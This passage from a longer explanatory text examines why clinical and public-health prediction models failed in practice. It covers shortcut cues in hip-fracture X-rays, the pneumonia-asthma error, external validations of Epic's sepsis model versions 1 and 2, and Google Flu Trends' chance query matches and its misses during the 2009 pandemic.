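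*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, along with records of how staff had taken each one, which public image collections usually lack. From the image alone, the models could predict the scanner model (AUC 1.00), its manufacturer (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). They predicted fractures about as well as priority orders, with an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only process variables, such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures without the image with an AUC of 0.89.

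To find out which cues the image model was using, the team paired each of the 207 test images showing a fracture with a similar image without one. They made the pairs progressively more alike.

| How the team chose images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on process variables | 0.52 |

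Once patients and circumstances were alike, the model did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem.

This was a weak model, however. The team reduced each image to 299 by 299 pixels and then to ten numbers, which could easily have removed fine detail such as a thin fracture line. The scanner was the strongest predictor of eight of those numbers. Only 572 training images showed a fracture. When the team repeated the test on a stronger model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, the AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. That model located the hip joint, then examined it at much higher resolution, and it was trained on more fractures. Adelaide had recorded fewer variables to match on, so the check was less strict, but an AUC of 0.99 makes a large effect unlikely.

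Badgeley and colleagues point out that using such cues is not always a fault. A system that works alone can reasonably use anything that predicts a fracture. A problem arises when a radiologist who already knows that the patient fell treats the model's score as separate evidence, because the score may partly reflect the fall. An outside buyer could not have run the check, because it required the hospital's confidential records.

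### Records of what staff did

Health records contain many process features, which record what staff did rather than the patient's condition. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year to see what predicted three-year survival. According to Badgeley and colleagues, the timing of the order predicted death better than the test's value did for 68% of the tests associated with mortality.

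Hospital staff usually draw blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of such patterns, explains that tests at other hours often go to patients whose condition has worried someone. A model that uses the hour of the test is therefore partly predicting from the staff's judgment. If the hospital changes its routine and starts drawing everyone's blood at night, the hour is no longer informative, because a night-time test no longer suggests that anyone is worried. Antibiotic orders, an input to the Epic sepsis model, raise a similar problem.

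Researchers had known for years that testing depends on illness. *Testing bias in clinical databases* (Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues, 2010) described laboratory testing as "never a random process". *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined a sample of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of a standard health classification had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. Anyone with time-stamped records could have compared a model that used only the timing of tests with one that used their results.

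A project in the mid-1990s found a more dangerous process effect before any patient was exposed to it. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate system that produced readable rules had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

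Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. The models had therefore estimated the risk of death under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to send somebody home needs to know the risk without it. Neither testing on held-out patients nor external validation at a hospital with the same practice would have revealed the error, because the asthma patients in those data would also have gone to intensive care.

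The project's researchers could have removed asthma from the neural networks, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what similar misleading patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could read and correct the weight on each input. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer type of readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and the same suspicious pattern appeared for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Risk also looked lower when nobody had measured blood urea nitrogen, presumably because doctors skip the test for patients who seem well.

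### A change of record system

In all of these cases, the cue was already in the data when the developers tested the model. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied a change that came later. In 2008 the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III, a widely used public database of intensive-care records, switched to new record software, and heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. The old items were empty for new patients, so a model built on them received no heart rate, even though the hospital still recorded it under the new number.

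The team predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data and retrained each model every year on data from all earlier years. They compared models using the raw item codes with models using 68 groups of equivalent items, which clinical experts had defined by hand.

| Model | Largest fall in AUC, raw codes | Largest fall in AUC, grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
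| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM network | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D network | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Yearly retraining did not prevent the drop, because at the time of the switch every past record used the old codes. Only the GRU-D network, which handles missing values explicitly, began to recover, and that took about two years of new data.

The usual tests on this database could not have shown the problem. To protect privacy, its curators had moved each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, so researchers pooled all the years and split the data at random. The random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on raw codes in this kind of test, but averaged 0.76 when tested on real future years. Nestor and colleagues needed a special agreement to get the year of each stay. Any user of the database could still see the switch from the two sets of codes, and Gong and colleagues had tested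 models across it in 2017. Hospital staff knew about the new software before it arrived.

### Checks before deployment

The easiest check is to predict the site or scanner from the input, but success shows only that the input contains the cue, not that the diagnostic model uses it. Networks can identify the hospital almost perfectly, so a more informative check is the AUC of a rule that uses the hospital alone, which shows how much a model could gain from the cue. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies a similar idea to particular image properties, though it covers only the cues for which someone has built a detector. Its detectors could separate positive from negative covid-19 images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

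Balancing the data on a suspected cue, as in the hip study, tests whether the model depends on that cue. This works only for recorded cues, and it discards most of the data. The strictest matching in the hip study left 411 of 5,970 test images. Balancing by source is impossible when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another.

Testing a model on hospitals left out of its training data can reveal reliance on cues that differ between hospitals, including ones nobody has thought of, but not on cues that are the same everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could pass at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency department patients, who do not have a tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognize a patient's sex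 and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so the accuracy that remained in their external test may have come partly from shortcuts.

Attributions estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. Inspecting them can reveal a cue that nobody suspected, as it did with the covid-19 markers, but attributions that look reasonable are weaker evidence that a model is free of such cues. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021) describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the highlighted areas matched those that radiologists considered important, yet the results still showed a bias from the choice of databases. Readable models like those of Caruana and colleagues show the effect of every input, but they need inputs that mean something individually, which pixels do not, and a clinician who knows, for example, that asthma is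 dangerous.

### Whether removing a shortcut helps elsewhere

There is some direct evidence that removing such a cue helps a model perform at other hospitals. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia model so that its output did not depend on whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard model and than earlier methods of handling such cues. However, the developers had to know which cue to remove. Training a model to ignore the source of the images would not have worked on the early covid-19 datasets, because source and diagnosis coincided exactly.

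More recent work gives reasons to expect only limited gains from removing one cue or collecting more images. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a covid-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on another from the same institution with overlapping dates, so a large drop can occur without a change of hospital. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that adding data does not necessarily cure shortcut learning, and presents software that flags suspect images for human review before training. The software makes known problems easier to find, but only a test at another site can show whether the cleaned data produce a better model there.

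Developers also have a reason to leave shortcuts in. In the prevalence experiment by Zech and colleagues, training on the balanced dataset instead of the most imbalanced one raised the AUC in Indiana from 0.641 to 0.732, though with wide margins of error, but lowered the internal AUC from 0.899 to 0.739. A developer with no outside data would have seen only the drop in internal AUC.

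## The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss cases. More than half of American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, and that software includes a model for predicting sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals turned the model on, so unlike most of the X-ray models, it interrupted doctors and nurses at work.

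Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which estimates risk from a weighted sum of the inputs and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotic orders (a process feature). The software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

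### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of Epic's training data. They used the scores the software had given 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

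At a threshold of 6, the results were as follows. The table fills in the remaining cells from the published counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. It produced alerts in 18% of hospitalizations. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Patients with sepsis were only about twice as likely as other patients to have an alert (33% versus 17%).

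Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who did not get timely antibiotics, the group an early warning could have helped most. The hospital would have had to look at about 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have missed more sepsis cases than the more than two-thirds that the model already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. If tuning meant choosing thresholds, it could not have changed the AUC either, because the weights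 in version 1 are the same at every hospital.

Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Both sides used that number but disagreed about whether finding those patients was worth nearly 7,000 alerts. The answer depends on how long each check takes and what else the staff would have done with the time.

### Labels and timing

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices differ between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when. Singh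 added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that his team defined the onset of sepsis differently.

The Michigan team counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also counted patients with a diagnosis code for sepsis, but only if they had two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other.

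A later study of the model's second version shows how much the definition of sepsis alone can affect measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and evaluated the same scores against three definitions. These were the CDC's definition, the one in Medicare's rules for measuring hospital quality, and Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.94 under Medicare's and 0.89 under Sepsis-3. The share of encounters with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition.

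For version 1, Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. This fits Singh's explanation, but the patients came from another hospital, which could also account for the difference.

Testers must also choose how soon sepsis has to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested version 1 in two emergency departments in Houston. They found that 7.6% of alerts were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, and 31.4% if sepsis at any point in the stay counted, even before the alert.

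### Scores from after the doctor has acted

The most serious timing problem is including scores from after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis. Researchers usually represent each hospital stay by its highest score before some cutoff, so a later cutoff can include more scores from after that point. The example below uses invented scores for three patients with sepsis and four without. It assumes that nobody suspected sepsis in the four without it, so their highest scores stay the same when the cutoff moves later.

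| | Before any order for tests or treatment | Before meeting the sepsis criteria | Whole stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A (sepsis) | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| Patient B (sepsis) | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Patient C (sepsis) | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| Four patients without sepsis | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Suppose patient A's doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order is an input to the model, so A's score rises from 5 to 9. At two o'clock A's organs begin to fail and A meets the formal criteria. A tester who counts every score up to two o'clock will credit the model with ranking A above all four healthy patients, although the doctor acted before the score rose. Patient C met the criteria before anyone ordered anything, so C's score is the same in the first two columns. If the tester counts scores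 from the whole stay, the ranking is perfect, but by the end of the stay the staff have diagnosed and treated everyone with sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using real scores from 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 with sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or blood lactate tests as signs that a clinician had recognized sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

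| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row is close to the 2021 result, which used a similar cutoff. So even the much-criticized 0.63 overstated how well the model gave early warning, because it included some scores from after treatment had begun. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that the model's inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

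The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 partly because the model relies on what clinicians do and partly because an earlier cutoff leaves any model with less information. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file at the first sign of recognition, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If Epic's model also lost 0.09 for lack of data, about 0.06 of its 0.15 drop came from relying on clinicians' orders. This is a rough estimate, because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that predicting sepsis early from these records is hard even without leakage.

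The team recalculated the AUC using only scores from before one kind of order at a time. The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the cutoff was a blood culture, which doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis. It fell to 0.61 when the cutoff was fluids.

A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that several organizations had used the same model in other workflows and published evidence of benefits to patients. In one such study, Cull and colleagues compared periods before and after their hospital introduced an alert, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. A poor predictor could still reduce deaths, for instance by making staff check patients more often. However, Dutta and colleagues warn that Cull's team identified sepsis from billing codes. If greater awareness led staff to record more mild cases, the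 death rate would have fallen even if no additional patient survived.

### Other hospitals

The Houston hospitals turned on version 1 in December 2022, a year and a half after the Michigan study appeared. Ostermayer and colleagues examined the following year's 145,885 emergency visits. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits, and 5,433 patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. The published sensitivity for sepsis within six hours was 14.7%, but that figure leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came at other times. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity to 10%. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

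Doctors could see these alerts, and the alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires. That would tend to make the model look better than it was. The researchers also point out that most of the patients were poor and either Hispanic or Black, so they probably differed from the patients in Epic's data. The researchers did not test whether this affected accuracy.

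In a study of nine hospitals in one network, version 1 was less accurate at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish there because many other patients also have abnormal vital signs and test results. In another comparison, reported by Becker's Hospital Review and using data from 2019 and 2020, the model was more accurate than standard bedside scores at its highest thresholds but missed more cases and gave later warnings.

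The number of alerts can also change without any change in the model's ability to rank patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts at 24 American hospitals before the pandemic and in its early months. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had covid-19, but the number of alerts differed greatly between patients with and without covid-19. If a hospital keeps its threshold fixed, a new mix of patients can therefore change the number of alerts staff have to handle. Suppose the software alerts staff to 18% of patients without covid-19 and 50% of patients with it. If covid-19 patients come to fill a third of the beds, the share of patients with alerts rises from 18% to about 29%, even if the hospital's AUC stays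 the same.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. Its inputs still include the medicines that patients receive. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

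Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using live scores from just after each system introduced it. They discarded scores recorded after the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To compare the sites, they found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

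| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory, Atlanta | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians recognized sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
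| Median warning time, correct alerts | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

These results are much better than those for version 1. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop at Mass General Brigham when they used the first order for cultures or antibiotics as the cutoff. But when they used the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the model may still be weak at recognizing sepsis early at some hospitals.

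The sensitivity of 60% excludes some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour until the results of a standard blood count arrive, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without those results. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as misses, sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. No model could have given much warning of these cases, but a hospital needs the lower figures to estimate how many of its sepsis cases the alert will catch.

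### Differences between sites

The same alert threshold can catch different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. A threshold of 35 gave a sensitivity of 60% at MetroHealth, but Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold, it would have missed more cases, and its staff could not have known this from the AUC. Even though MetroHealth had the highest AUC, a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

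Some of the difference in AUC comes from the mix of patients. At Emory and MetroHealth, the typical visit lasted about five hours, and most sepsis began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients stayed longer and were often seriously ill for other reasons. For any model, ranking a patient with sepsis above someone who goes home the same afternoon is easier than ranking them above another patient in intensive care.

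This effect was strong in Dutta and colleagues' data. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. As with the pooled X-rays from two hospitals, many easy comparisons between different kinds of patient raise the overall figure. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor on a ward.

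Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct at 60% sensitivity. Version 2 did better at every site. Version 1's range is relevant to the 2021 dispute because its AUC differed by almost 0.2 between systems even though the model, the definition of sepsis and the cutoff were the same. Epic's reported AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 falls within this range. Besides the differences in labels and timing, patients at Epic's training hospitals may have been easier to rank than Michigan's. However, the two studies are not directly comparable, since the later one included emergency visits that did not lead to admission.

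These results don't show how much local tuning helps, because all four systems had tuned version 2 before using it, and Epic had changed the type of model and the label at the same time. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86, well within the range of the tuned sites. Tuning might still have improved it, but only a comparison of tuned and untuned scores on the same patients could show that. Tuning does not make hospitals alike, since the four systems' thresholds still ranged from 14 to 37.

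### How staff experience the alerts

Bedside staff see a sequence of scores, which an AUC based on the highest score of each stay does not reflect. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also tested the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues obtained higher AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours, but a similarly low share of correct alerts, 3% to 5%. Part of the difference in AUC may be due to tuning, and part may be because Tuttle's team compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay.

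Hospitals can reduce the burden by muting further alerts for some hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend this but note that it cannot make the alerts more accurate. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC for individual predictions to 0.53. Many patients who later developed sepsis had an early false alert, and the muting that followed silenced the alert that would have come closer to the onset.

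The clinical criteria also may not mark the right moment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Most of these studies count an alert two hours before that point as an early warning, but many clinicians would have started antibiotics five hours before the alert.

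### What was visible before 2021

Version 1 of the model would have disappointed its users even if nothing about sepsis or hospitals had changed. Users wanted to be alerted to sepsis before they had noticed it themselves, and Epic's test had measured something else. The two best warning signs were therefore already present in the model's design.

One problem was the label. The model learned from billed cases, with the onset set at the clinician's first intervention, so it had no examples of sepsis that everyone missed. Epic knew this from the start. Its customers could in principle find out, since the company said they had "complete transparency" into the model, but in practice the information did not reach them reliably. Singh described a label based on billing codes and the time of intervention, while Ostermayer and colleagues, who worked at another customer, wrote that Epic had used lactate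 values to identify sepsis.

The other sign was that the inputs included antibiotics. Anyone who knew this could have asked what the score would be before a clinician ordered them, and by 2019 it was public that the variables included medication. Researchers had also known for years that tests and orders reflect what clinicians already suspect. Both signs pointed directly to the fault that Kamran and colleagues later measured, although a hospital could not have estimated its size from either.

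The lack of independent validation was easier to see but was a less specific warning sign, because many models that may have worked well had not been independently validated either. One regional health system had posted an evaluation in 2019, without peer review, but hundreds of hospitals were using the model before the Michigan study appeared. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial in the same issue as the study, but those hospitals had already adopted the model.

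Hospitals using the model could have tested its accuracy themselves. The software stored a score for every patient every 15 minutes, and patients' records showed who developed sepsis and when staff first ordered antibiotics, so the Michigan researchers needed no new data for their tests. Mass General Brigham later ran version 2 for more than five months without showing the scores to clinicians, to measure their accuracy before deciding whether to use them. Researchers outside Epic's customer base had neither the scores nor the full documentation, which only customers can see, even for version 2.

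## Google Flu Trends

From November 2008 to August 2015, Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate flu levels in the United States, and later in more than two dozen other countries. The CDC bases the official US figures on reports from clinics and doctors' practices of the share of visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These figures take one to two weeks to appear. Flu Trends estimated the same share within about a day. Anyone could later check its estimates against the official figures, whereas outsiders could not check Epic's sepsis scores.

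Flu Trends' estimates were badly wrong twice. They almost entirely missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and they were too high nearly every week from 2011 to 2013.

### How the 2008 model worked

The model's developers, from Google and the CDC, described it in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009). They started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States between 2003 and 2008. Each exact wording was a separate query, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" counted as two. They divided each query's weekly count in each location by the total number of searches there that week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like growth in flu.

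They then tested each query on its own as a predictor of the CDC's figure in each of nine regions, using 128 weeks of data per region from flu seasons between September 2003 and March 2007. For each query they used four-fold cross-validation, fitting a model to 96 weeks at a time and correlating its estimates with the CDC's figures for the other 32. This gave 36 correlations per query, four from each region. They transformed these to spread out values close to 1, then averaged them to get the query's score.

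To decide how many queries to keep, the team added up the search shares of the top-scoring queries and checked how well the total matched the held-out weeks. The match was best with 45 queries, all of which seemed related to flu. Google never published the list, but Ginsberg and colleagues gave its topics, which included flu complications, cold remedies, symptoms and antibiotics.

The final model was a single line:

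logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q) + ε.

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that use one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. The logit of a share x is its log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). The team estimated one β₀ and one β₁ for the whole country from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). If β₁ were 1, doubling the searches would roughly double the estimated visits, regardless of why people were searching. The formula has no term for the time of year or for the CDC's latest figure. It also doesn't weight the queries separately, so a surge in one popular query could raise the whole estimate.

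The final test by Ginsberg and colleagues was a proper temporal validation. It covered 42 later weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, which they had not used to choose the queries or fit the line. The model's correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across the regions, and the lowest was 0.92. During the winter of 2007–08, the team sent the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions of the model, so part of the record came from live use.

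### What a correlation of 0.97 left out

A correlation shows whether two series rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. If the true figures over four weeks are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and a model estimates 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every estimate is double the true figure. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), a later account by Google's engineers, says they cared mainly about when a flu season started and peaked, and treated its size as secondary. But it also mentions that health officials use such estimates to decide how to stock and distribute vaccine, and the size of the season matters for those decisions.

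Flu Trends was trained to match the CDC's figures for doctor visits with flu-like symptoms, but many patients with a fever and a cough have some other infection. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) compared five seasons of Flu Trends estimates with the share of laboratory samples that tested positive for influenza. The estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the laboratory results, compared with 0.94 with the doctor-visit figures. The doctor-visit figures had a correlation of 0.85 with the laboratory results, so some of the mismatch between Flu Trends and the laboratory results came from the CDC's measure, and Flu Trends added more.

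### Fifty million candidates

Among 50 million candidate queries, some will match the flu data by chance, and the less independent information the data contain, the closer the best chance matches will be. If the CDC's figures for one region and all the queries were pure noise, with every week unrelated to the one before, the best query would have a correlation of about 0.46 over 128 weeks, far below what the chosen queries achieved. But flu rises and falls smoothly about once a year, as do many searches, so neighboring weeks contain much the same information. If the 128 weeks contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the best chance match would have a correlation of about 0.91, and if they contained only as much as ten, it would be 0.99.

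The 100 best queries in the 2009 paper included some unrelated to flu, such as "high school basketball", which made the list because the basketball season runs through the winter, and "oscar nominations", which ranked 81st. The model used only the top 45. Of the other 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, and these made up more than half of that group's search volume. The team did not remove basketball by hand; it ranked too low to be included. They had chosen not to filter queries by topic, partly because they would have known the method did not work if irrelevant queries had topped the list.

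Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against chance matches in two ways. A query had to fit in all nine regions, which is much less likely to happen by chance than a fit in one, and it had to predict weeks left out of the fitting. These checks rule out coincidences peculiar to one region or a few weeks, but not a query that tracks winter, because winter comes to all nine regions and falls in the held-out weeks too. The final test has the same weakness, since flu peaked in February 2008, and it often peaks in February. Searches for bronchitis or a cough remedy may rise every winter even when there is little flu. David Lazer, a political scientist who led the best-known critique of the system, told Live Science, in *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, that the first model was "part flu detector, and part winter detector".

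Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, disputes that starting with a huge number of candidate series must lead to overfitting. In her example, a researcher tests 10,000 candidates, and each irrelevant one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, so on average one irrelevant candidate is kept. With 50 million candidates, the same threshold would let through 5,000. A researcher could use a far stricter test, but the calculation works only if they know how often an irrelevant series passes. Irrelevant series that share flu's season pass much more often than the formula for independent weeks implies.

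### The first wave of the 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) compared the estimates with the official figures in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, another paper from Google and the CDC. Between late March and early August the correlation was 0.29, excluding two weeks around the beginning of May that they left out because of the enormous news coverage. In the larger second wave, from August to December, the original model's correlation was back at 0.92, but its estimates were still much too low. Over the whole pandemic period they averaged 1.4 percentage points below the CDC's figures.

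Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much of the first wave the model detected. At the national peak, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while Flu Trends' highest estimate was 1.5%. The model detected about 3% of the wave's illness above the normal seasonal level. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency visits in the worst week, but the estimate for New York State never rose above 1.4%.

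Olson and colleagues found a high national correlation for this wave, with an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91. The difference from Cook and colleagues' 0.29 probably comes from the choice of weeks. Olson's team included the two weeks of heavy news coverage, one of which was the peak of the wave, and a single shared spike can produce a high correlation. Neither number reflects how little the estimates moved from their usual level.

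Cook and colleagues traced much of the problem to the mix of queries. Searches for flu complications and their symptoms, including the misspelling "pnumonia", made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the model implied for the number of doctor visits. A model based only on "symptoms of flu" would have kept following the CDC's figures closely, whereas "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" gave estimates that were too low. Searches that named influenza increased, but they were only about 1% of the model's volume.

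The season may also have mattered, because people who fall ill in spring may use different search terms. The CDC's figures also depend on behavior. People with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks, which raised those figures without any change in how many people were ill. Cook and colleagues could not say how much each factor contributed, but the relation between searches and doctor visits had changed, which makes this a concept shift.

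### The revised model

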